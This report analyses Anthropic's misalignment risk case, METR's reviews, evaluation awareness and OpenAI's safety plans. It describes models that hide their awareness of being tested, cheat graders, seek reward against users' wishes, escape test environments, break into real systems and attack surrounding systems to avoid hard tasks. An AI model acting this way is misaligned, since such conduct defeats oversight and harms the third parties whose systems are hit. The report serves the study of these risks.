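Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of what a model computes in a particular situation. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's Constitution. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment. The report covers eight ways such a computation could lead to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, corrupting future models, escaping Anthropic's control and interfering with governments.

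Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, so that it affects behaviour across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, so that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The total risk is

P₁H₁U₁ + P₂H₂U₂ + P₃H₃U₃

For each kind, P is the probability that it exists, H is the harm to expect if it does, and U is the share of that harm that Anthropic would fail to prevent. Anthropic describes these terms in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". With invented numbers, known misalignment might contribute 1 × 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit of harm, pervasive misalignment 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5, and context-dependent misalignment 0.05 × 200 × 0.1 = 1, for a total of 7. If the chance of pervasive misalignment were 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the total would be 52, so the assessment depends heavily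 on how well Anthropic can support one small probability.

| Anthropic's claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of whether they can reason or act without leaving signs of it |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour seen in tests and in use |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned test models, checks on training, alignment assessments |
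| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, with less confidence |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring and security |
| 6. It is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Partly Claim 1 |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Analysis of the eight pathways |
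| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgements about how hard it would be and who would want it |

Mowshowitz objects most to Claim 7. He argues that showing eight imagined disasters are unlikely provides little evidence about a ninth, especially when Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind. He also disagrees with Claim 6, because Anthropic has probably done nothing about misalignment that has spread through a model unnoticed.

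### Whether the models can hide

Claim 1 comes first because several of the others depend on it. Anthropic looked for the skills a model would need to deceive its overseers and found its models poor at all of them: reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of written reasoning, disguising actions, and choosing when to misbehave.

The claim determines how much Anthropic can learn when a model passes an alignment assessment. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is severely misaligned. The assessment passes 95 per cent of aligned models but only 5 per cent of misaligned ones, because they can't hide their misalignment. A model that passes then has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being misaligned. If misaligned models could hide well enough to pass as often as aligned ones, the chance would still be 10 per cent after the test.

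Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claim 1 is hard to test, because a model that was good at hiding might also hide how good it was. Mowshowitz still thinks the claim is probably true for now, but expects it to become less true as models improve.

### The evidence for the other claims

There is plenty of evidence of known misalignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two problems behind the summer's incidents, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Researchers from Anthropic and other organisations have studied simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. Claim 2 is that none of this is likely to cause a catastrophe, which is compatible with a lot of smaller harm.

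How quickly Anthropic notices such behaviour also matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, until August, when it was gathering material for METR. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but gives much less assurance that anyone would have looked soon without a prompt from outside.

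Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence. Earlier models trained in similar ways did not turn out to be severely misaligned. Models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave tended to do so conspicuously. Checks on the training process found that it was somewhat unlikely to produce severe misalignment, and the alignment assessments did not detect any.

One of the checks used a Claude Mythos model to look for training tasks that might reward seeking power. Mowshowitz thinks this is useful but points out that it works only if models solve the tasks in the intended way. For example, a task to repair a program looks harmless, but if the program can't be honestly repaired, training will reward whatever trick gets it accepted.

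A related experiment in the report shows how hard a misaligned model can be to assess. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to maximise its reward on each task. The trained model cheated more often wherever it could identify a reward or a grader, including on kinds of task it had not trained on, but otherwise still looked fairly well aligned. In one coding test, it cheated significantly less when researchers described the exercise as a test for cheating, because being honest was then the way to do well. The same description made no significant difference to the model before this training. An assessor who relied on the version described as a test for cheating would have underestimated how much the trained model cheated.

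### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. A model can have this ability and still behave the same way whether or not it expects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance, and Claude's Constitution encourages it. If a model lacks evaluation invariance, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that it will behave well in use.

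Models often recognise tests without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The previous model identified evaluations less often (72 per cent) but disclosed its awareness more often (11 per cent).

In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model than those in the August report, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Suppose researchers run 100 tests of such a model, and it misbehaves one time in ten when it does not suspect a test. It would be unsuspecting in only four runs, and there is about a two-thirds chance that it would behave well in all four. For a 95 per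 cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once, the researchers would need about 29 unsuspecting runs, or 725 tests in all. This is the pessimistic case, because a model that considers that it might be in a test may not believe it, or may not act on it.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often models act on their awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools examines the model's internals during an automated audit, and a judge scores the link between test awareness and the model's choices. Awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been without it, or by how much. Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini shows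 that test awareness can make a model's choices either better or worse.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they are aware of being tested. Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), he reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. Anthropic argues in the August report that awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that awareness would have the largest effect on a dangerously misaligned model, which has the most to gain from passing. An average over mostly well-behaved models would not reveal this.

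A model's belief that its situation is simulated can also make it behave worse. In July, the UK institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model states in its reasoning that the situation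 is simulated.

This incident became public ten days before the Risk Report, and Anthropic had not yet assessed the transcripts. When it did, it agreed with the institute that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

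### METR's verdict

For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". METR (2025) had more information for an earlier pilot report because it also obtained unpublished evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. Anthropic had the right to redact the new review or veto its publication but did neither.

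Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

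In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on the February report's case about automated research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by other evidence, including its own tests of what the model could do.

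Both times, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not that Anthropic had demonstrated it. On misalignment, METR's confidence came more from the models' shortcomings than from years of research on aligning models and checking whether they are aligned. Google DeepMind calls this an inability argument, and Shah and colleagues expected that such arguments might soon stop applying. Anthropic's list of limitations in its case includes the possibility that relevant abilities or inclinations will change suddenly with scale.

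### What would have made the case stronger

Anthropic could test METR's doubt about detection by having one team train models to be severely misaligned and good at concealing it, and then having its usual assessors look for those models. Anthropic had an alignment goal that called for this kind of work, but retired that goal the day before METR's review came out.

The second gap is the size of the effect that cheema asks about. Researchers could run the same scenarios twice, once normally and once after altering the model's internal activity to make it less aware of the test, and publish how often it misbehaved in each. If a model misbehaved in 2 of 1,000 normal runs and 40 of 1,000 altered ones, the first figure would be badly misleading. If both counts were close to 2, the 96 per cent figure would be much less worrying. Apollo Research (2026) notes that assessors of Claude Mythos Preview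 used this kind of intervention, and argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to do the same. The method has limits, because changing a model's internal activity may affect more than its awareness of the test.

Better tests of covert capabilities would also help. If researchers trained a model intensively at concealment before testing it, a low score would be more convincing because the model would be less likely to be holding back. But this would only strengthen the argument METR already accepted, and researchers would have to repeat the training and testing for each more capable model. Evidence that the assessments work might stay valid for longer, though researchers would also need to recheck it as models got better at deception.

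Anthropic commented on METR's review before publication. In response, METR changed some wording and improved part of its method, but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic had also just announced, on 15 October, that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

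With more access, METR has already disagreed more sharply with another part of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But readers cannot check much of the evidence for METR's more recent findings, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

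## OpenAI's move from alignment plans to preparedness categories

OpenAI has changed how it plans safety research several times. In 2022, it started from a training method that worked and planned for when people could no longer judge the results. In 2023, it assigned a single problem to one team and set a deadline. Since that team closed, OpenAI's main public plan has been a list of dangerous capabilities, which is easier to turn into tests and safeguards than into a research agenda.

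### A plan built on human feedback

Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the first plan in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They began with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI had just used to train InstructGPT. People preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Training InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human work.

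Human feedback stops working when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so the second part of OpenAI's plan was to train AI to help them judge. In one experiment, a model wrote criticisms of summaries, and readers who saw the criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws.

The third part was to train AI to do alignment research. Leike and his co-authors knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, so they hoped to build a system that could find better methods faster than people could. They thought people could supervise the system's work because judging alignment research should be much easier than producing it.

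Most of the plan depends on that last claim, which is doubtful for the research that matters most. Suppose an AI proposes a training method and predicts that it will prevent deception in models far more capable than today's. Researchers can check the reasoning and test the method on current models, but they can't yet test it on the more capable ones. Leike and his co-authors also acknowledged that the weakest AI able to help with alignment research might already be dangerous, and that OpenAI was investing too little in interpretability and robustness.

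OpenAI still held to this plan in 2023, when its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed using AI to help people evaluate complex outputs in the short term and to come up with new alignment ideas in the longer term.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI much smarter than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI. They wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years.

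The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to run many copies. This was the third part of the 2022 plan, now with a deadline. The team would need a training method that didn't depend on people understanding everything, a way to check the resulting model, and a test of the whole process. To run that test, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods detected the misalignment. Anthropic later made a similar exercise part of its alignment goal but completed only some of it.

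The team's best-known result is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). Nobody can yet study people supervising superhuman AI, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, many of them wrong, and measured how much of GPT-4's ability survived:

share of gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

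Here W is the weak supervisor's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is its score after training on the weak supervisor's answers. If W is 60, C is 80 and S is 70, the strong model has recovered half the gap between W and C. If it had just copied the supervisor's mistakes, S would be 60 and it would have recovered none of the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 once the researchers trained it to favor its own confident answers over its supervisor's. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to how labs align their products. The comparison is also imperfect because a future model trained on a vast amount of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so more likely to copy them than GPT-4 was to copy GPT-2's.

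The team also funded outside research through a $10 million grant programme. Some of the team's other work came out after it closed, including a sparse autoencoder that represented GPT-4's internal activity with 16 million features.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic.

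OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Because that amount was fixed, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's total grew, even if OpenAI had kept the promise. If the total had grown tenfold in four years, the share would have fallen to 2 per cent. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving its 20 per cent and that managers repeatedly refused its requests. This suggests that a guaranteed safety budget, which Williams and Freund later proposed for Anthropic, is worth little unless outsiders can see what the team receives.

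### From one problem to a list of capabilities

OpenAI had meanwhile developed a different kind of plan, the Preparedness Framework, which describes how it tracks, evaluates, forecasts and protects against catastrophic risks. It published the first version in December 2023 as a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). This version had four risk categories, each with four levels from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue to develop it only if that risk was high or lower.

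OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a revision that focuses more sharply on the risks that matter most. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A capability becomes a tracked category if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five tests can become research categories.

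| Category in December 2023 | Place in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological tracked; nuclear and radiological a research category |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication research categories |
| Persuasion | Dropped |
| None | Two new research categories: sandbagging (doing badly on a test on purpose) and undermining safeguards |

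The revision also reduced the levels to two, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new route to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

Tracked categories therefore give research a deadline, as thresholds do at other labs. For each research category, OpenAI promises to work out the threat model and find better ways to measure the capability, but no release depends on the results. This includes OpenAI's work on misalignment, because the research categories cover sandbagging and undermining safeguards, both abilities that a deceptive model would need. Google DeepMind's section on deceptive alignment, published two months earlier, was also exploratory.

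In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) tentatively thought the new structure more sensible than the old one. He welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, since the first version had contained one "extremely frustrating" sentence on alignment. But he found the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate, and wrote that OpenAI hadn't said how sure it must be that any safeguard worked. He also worried about the cybersecurity threshold, which mattered most because only that category triggered safeguards against misalignment.

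### Why persuasion disappeared

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its preparedness categories, saying that the risks did not fit its new criteria. It said it would address them through rules on how its models behave, limits on using the models for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that many of the problems need a society-wide response, but thought OpenAI should still track them. He pointed to the Critical level in the 2023 version, which described a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He also asked OpenAI's model o3, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

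The Critical threshold is the better argument for keeping persuasion as a category. A somewhat more persuasive chatbot might do slow damage of a kind that the 2025 criteria exclude. But a model that could talk almost anyone into anything could also persuade the people deciding whether to release it, and by then society might respond too late. OpenAI could have kept the Critical level and dropped the lower ones.

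In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a companion to its Preparedness Framework, to show how its practices fit California's law and the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Two of the new document's four risk areas, harmful manipulation and loss of control, are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The company therefore has a list of serious risks that it chose itself and a longer list shaped by regulation.

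### Learning from released models

OpenAI explained the thinking behind its choices in a web page in early 2025. In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, it sorts failures into three kinds:

- Human misuse, in which people use AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values. The examples range from scams and personalised propaganda to harm "at a new scale".
- Misaligned AI, whose behaviour is out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent.
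- Societal disruption, such as rising inequality, shifts in social norms, or authoritarian states pulling ahead because they use AGI more effectively.

These categories resemble Google DeepMind's areas for misuse, misalignment and structural risk, but OpenAI uses them differently. Google DeepMind used each area to work out what research it needed. OpenAI says it moves forward in small steps, measuring as it goes, rather than working backward from "hypothetical end states". None of its five principles (embracing uncertainty, defence in depth, methods that scale, human control and community effort) is specific to one kind of failure.

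The argument depends on how OpenAI now expects AGI to arrive. OpenAI used to expect a sudden moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers can learn little about later systems from early ones, and they can prepare only by practising extreme caution. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it held back GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

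In the 2023 essay, OpenAI also argued that planning without experience is very difficult, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. A gradual transition gives people and institutions time to see what is happening and to write rules while the stakes are fairly low. It also reduces the number of situations in which the first attempt has to succeed. OpenAI added that it would change course significantly if the balance shifted, for instance because releases were empowering criminals or speeding up an unsafe race.

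Google DeepMind also assumes that progress will be roughly continuous, but uses the assumption to decide which research can wait. OpenAI needs a stronger version of this assumption to justify releasing models to the public. It has to assume that it will learn something about the next model from each release, and that any harm along the way will be small enough to recover from.

OpenAI rejects planning for a distant, finished superintelligence, as the Superalignment team was set up to do, but it still works backward from some future risks. It says that its tests often start from a threat model and that it tries to develop safeguards well before a risk materialises. The Critical levels in its Preparedness Framework also describe harms that no model could cause when OpenAI defined those levels.

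### The burden of proof

*A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* gives the personal view of an author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues against building superintelligence. The author wasn't writing on behalf of the whole organisation, and was glad that OpenAI had published the page and asked for criticism.

The main objection is that OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof. The company says it believes greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, but acknowledges that this is "not yet proven". The author regards this as a bet that some level of AI ability is high enough to solve alignment but too low to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where either level is, or whether the first comes before the second. The author argues that an organisation proposing to build something it thinks could kill everyone should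 have to show that it won't before building it.

The author also rejects the idea that safety science requires building ever more capable systems. The piece argues that people can predict from the history of life on Earth that less intelligent creatures tend to lose out to more intelligent ones, without running a dangerous experiment to confirm it. It compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement about global warming.

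Another complaint is that OpenAI left out limitations it had previously admitted. In 2023 it said its current alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people won't be able to supervise AI much smarter than themselves. Yet in 2025 it cited AI-written criticism, from a June 2022 paper, as an example of a method that scales. It also recommended secure containment without mentioning that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had doubted in 2015 that containment would stop anything except accidental errors.

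The first example is weaker than the author suggests. OpenAI's 2023 admission was about methods that rely on unaided human judgement, and AI-written criticism is an attempt to overcome that limit. It may fail, but using it as an example doesn't contradict the admission. Omitting the admission from the 2025 page still matters, because a reader of that page would not learn that OpenAI had expected its main alignment technique to stop working.

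OpenAI expects a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s, and expects that change to begin within a few years. Progress on that scale could be continuous and still leave no time to learn from each step.

### AI as a "mere tool"

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's page mostly very good given its assumptions, but he disputes those assumptions. The most important is that AI will remain a "mere tool" that people direct. He considers this possible in theory but expects competition to make it nearly impossible, because people will give goals to systems that have none and remove humans from decisions once humans only add delay.

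If companies across an economy hand decisions to AI to stay competitive, people could become unable to take control back, even if nobody misuses the AI and it does exactly what the companies want. Mowshowitz would make this risk a fourth category, or at least name it explicitly, because OpenAI's examples of societal disruption all assume that humans still run society. Suppose, for example, that two insurers use AI to settle claims. One has a person approve each decision, which takes a day. The other lets its AI pay at once and wins customers, so the first insurer drops the approvals, and people lose some control.

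Mowshowitz's criticism of the other two categories has consequences for research. OpenAI illustrates misalignment with an AI that acts on behalf of its user and has unintended effects. A team that planned from this example might neglect an AI that acts only for itself. And if misuse means breaking the law or violating democratic values, researchers must decide what those values are before they can build a test. Mowshowitz notes that the worry about someone making a virus with AI has little to do with whether doing so is illegal.

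He partly agreed with OpenAI on iterative deployment, supporting it for the models of early 2025 only if the company also used it to work out when to stop. He drew a different lesson from GPT-2 than OpenAI did. He argued that the caution wasn't a mistake just because the fears proved unfounded, since nobody knew what the model would do in public and OpenAI tested it while it could still turn it off.

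OpenAI has since moved some way towards his view. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 OpenAI essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would have less need for such limits if it were confident that AI would remain a tool however capable it became. But Altman and Brockman also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they have not accepted MIRI's conclusion.

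### What models learn from a grader

OpenAI's 2022 plan rested on the assumption that a model trained on good ratings will learn to do what the raters intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), by a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes a July 2026 experiment relevant to that assumption.

The researchers wanted to know whether a model is trying to do what people want or trying to satisfy its grader. Ordinary behaviour can't reveal this, because a good grader rewards what people want, so both motives lead to the same answer. To separate the two, they took versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed.

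For example, researchers might teach a model that its developers like short answers and its grader likes long ones. If the model then writes long answers, it is probably following the grader. To check that it doesn't just prefer long answers, they could teach another copy the reverse. With invented numbers, an early version might follow the grader in 50 of 100 such conflicts and a later version in 70. The difference would show the effect of the training between the two versions.

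Højmark and colleagues found that later versions sided more with the grader. More reinforcement learning had made the model more inclined to seek reward, even when it believed this wasn't what people wanted.

Comparing versions from a single run is a strength, because they differ mainly in how much training they have had. The lack of safety training makes the effect easier to see, but means the experiment can't show how strongly a released model seeks reward. The experiment also covers only one run of one model, and beliefs that researchers have just instilled may affect behaviour differently from beliefs a model has formed by itself.

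Even so, the result raises a problem for a plan that relies on better feedback. A model whose goal is its grader's approval will behave well where the grader is accurate, which includes most tests, but badly where the grader is wrong or absent. Debate and AI-written criticism can make a grader more accurate, but they may not give the model any other reason to behave well.

### The first Critical rating

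In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model was a research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI never planned to release it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the incident by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do.

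A few weeks later OpenAI had a second problem. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
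- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run.

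By September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, the first model to be rated so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests run by experts, it broke into a well-protected browser and took over a well-protected operating system.

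These results concern misuse if a criminal is directing the model. But after Hugging Face, OpenAI also had to consider a model doing such things unasked. It therefore required protection against both, which made a cybersecurity threshold a reason for alignment work.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests that used known ways round safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
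| Attacked surrounding systems to avoid solving a very hard task | 56% of tests | None |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many flags |

The second row shows the most striking result, from a test that OpenAI designed around the Hugging Face incident. That makes the test relevant, but OpenAI also knew which failure it was looking for while it prepared Astra. A model could learn to avoid that failure and still have others. The coding simulation reported in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) covers more ordinary work, and the improvement there was much smaller.

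OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, and initially limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had first rated a model High in cybersecurity only in February.

The UK AI Security Institute published outside evidence for the rating on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took it over without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

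The test conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. The test is therefore good evidence of the models' ability, which the rating measures, but poor evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version against a company that is actively defending its network. The institute considers the test to support the Critical rating for both models.

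The threshold worked in that OpenAI noticed the danger, slowed down and built protections before release, but it did not prevent the July incident. OpenAI had rated Sol only High, and a research model of similar scale had already broken into another company's systems. The 2025 framework makes safeguards during development mandatory only at the Critical level, which was one level too late. The incident is also a problem for iterative deployment, because the harm came from a model that OpenAI had never deployed, and OpenAI could not have learned of the danger from public use of it.

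### Planning by stage

On 18 August, OpenAI said that it needed a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework and that it would "evolve" the framework. Three months later it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes its practices at each stage of a model's life, from research through use by staff to public release. OpenAI combines several kinds of protection at each stage, and a model has to pass a safety review to reach the next stage.

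According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on containing and monitoring the model. It must rely more on alignment, together with safeguards against misuse, once staff use the model for real work, and more still once the public does. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release.

This arrangement addresses a weakness of the capability list, which led OpenAI to assess how dangerous a model was without paying enough attention to where it was running. It also makes a good measure of alignment more urgent, because OpenAI has to decide when a model is aligned enough for people to use it more freely. The Preparedness Framework had set no deadline for research on such a measure.

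OpenAI is trying to turn the new practices into rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal and is still working on a framework for them. It had apparently not released a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

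It is also unclear how much authority the people behind the framework still have. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Outsiders may soon be better able to judge OpenAI's safety work. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that labs like itself should undergo independent audits before releasing new systems. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

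## Risks and research that the categories leave out

The outside assessors at OpenAI will examine subjects derived from the labs' main risk categories. A risk can be missing from a plan because the lab set it aside, the lab's definitions exclude it, or it falls between two categories. A lab may also put off research that looks slow. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan has an example of each. The plan is still current, since Shah and Farquhar called it the best place to read about their team's overall vision in July 2026.

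### Mistakes

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave mistakes out of their research plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent severe ones, as it already does with human mistakes. They argue that a system built to withstand attackers should also withstand accidents. They also expect AI to make fewer mistakes as it becomes more capable, and companies will improve its capability anyway.

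However, capability doesn't help when information is missing. Hospital staff often tell each other important facts without recording them. If a nurse tells a doctor that a drug made a patient ill but nobody records it, an AI that reads only the digital records might recommend the same drug.

Shah and colleagues name two settings in which a mistake could still cause severe harm. The first is scientific research, where an AI might create something dangerous without realising it. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists have already published warnings about mirror life, but an AI might come across a danger that nobody has foreseen. The second is war, where the stakes are extreme and competition may push armies to use AI despite the risks.

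The military exception weakens the general argument. Safety engineering works only if people use it, and competition gives them a reason not to. Uber's test car in Tempe had automatic emergency braking, but engineers had switched it off.

### Failures among many agents

Google DeepMind says it leaves out structural risks because each one often needs its own approach, and many need new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily create. Its examples range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to surveillance that makes a dictatorship permanent. But the category also covers harm from interacting AI agents, and two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that researchers can study and fix some of that harm in a lab.

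*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less.

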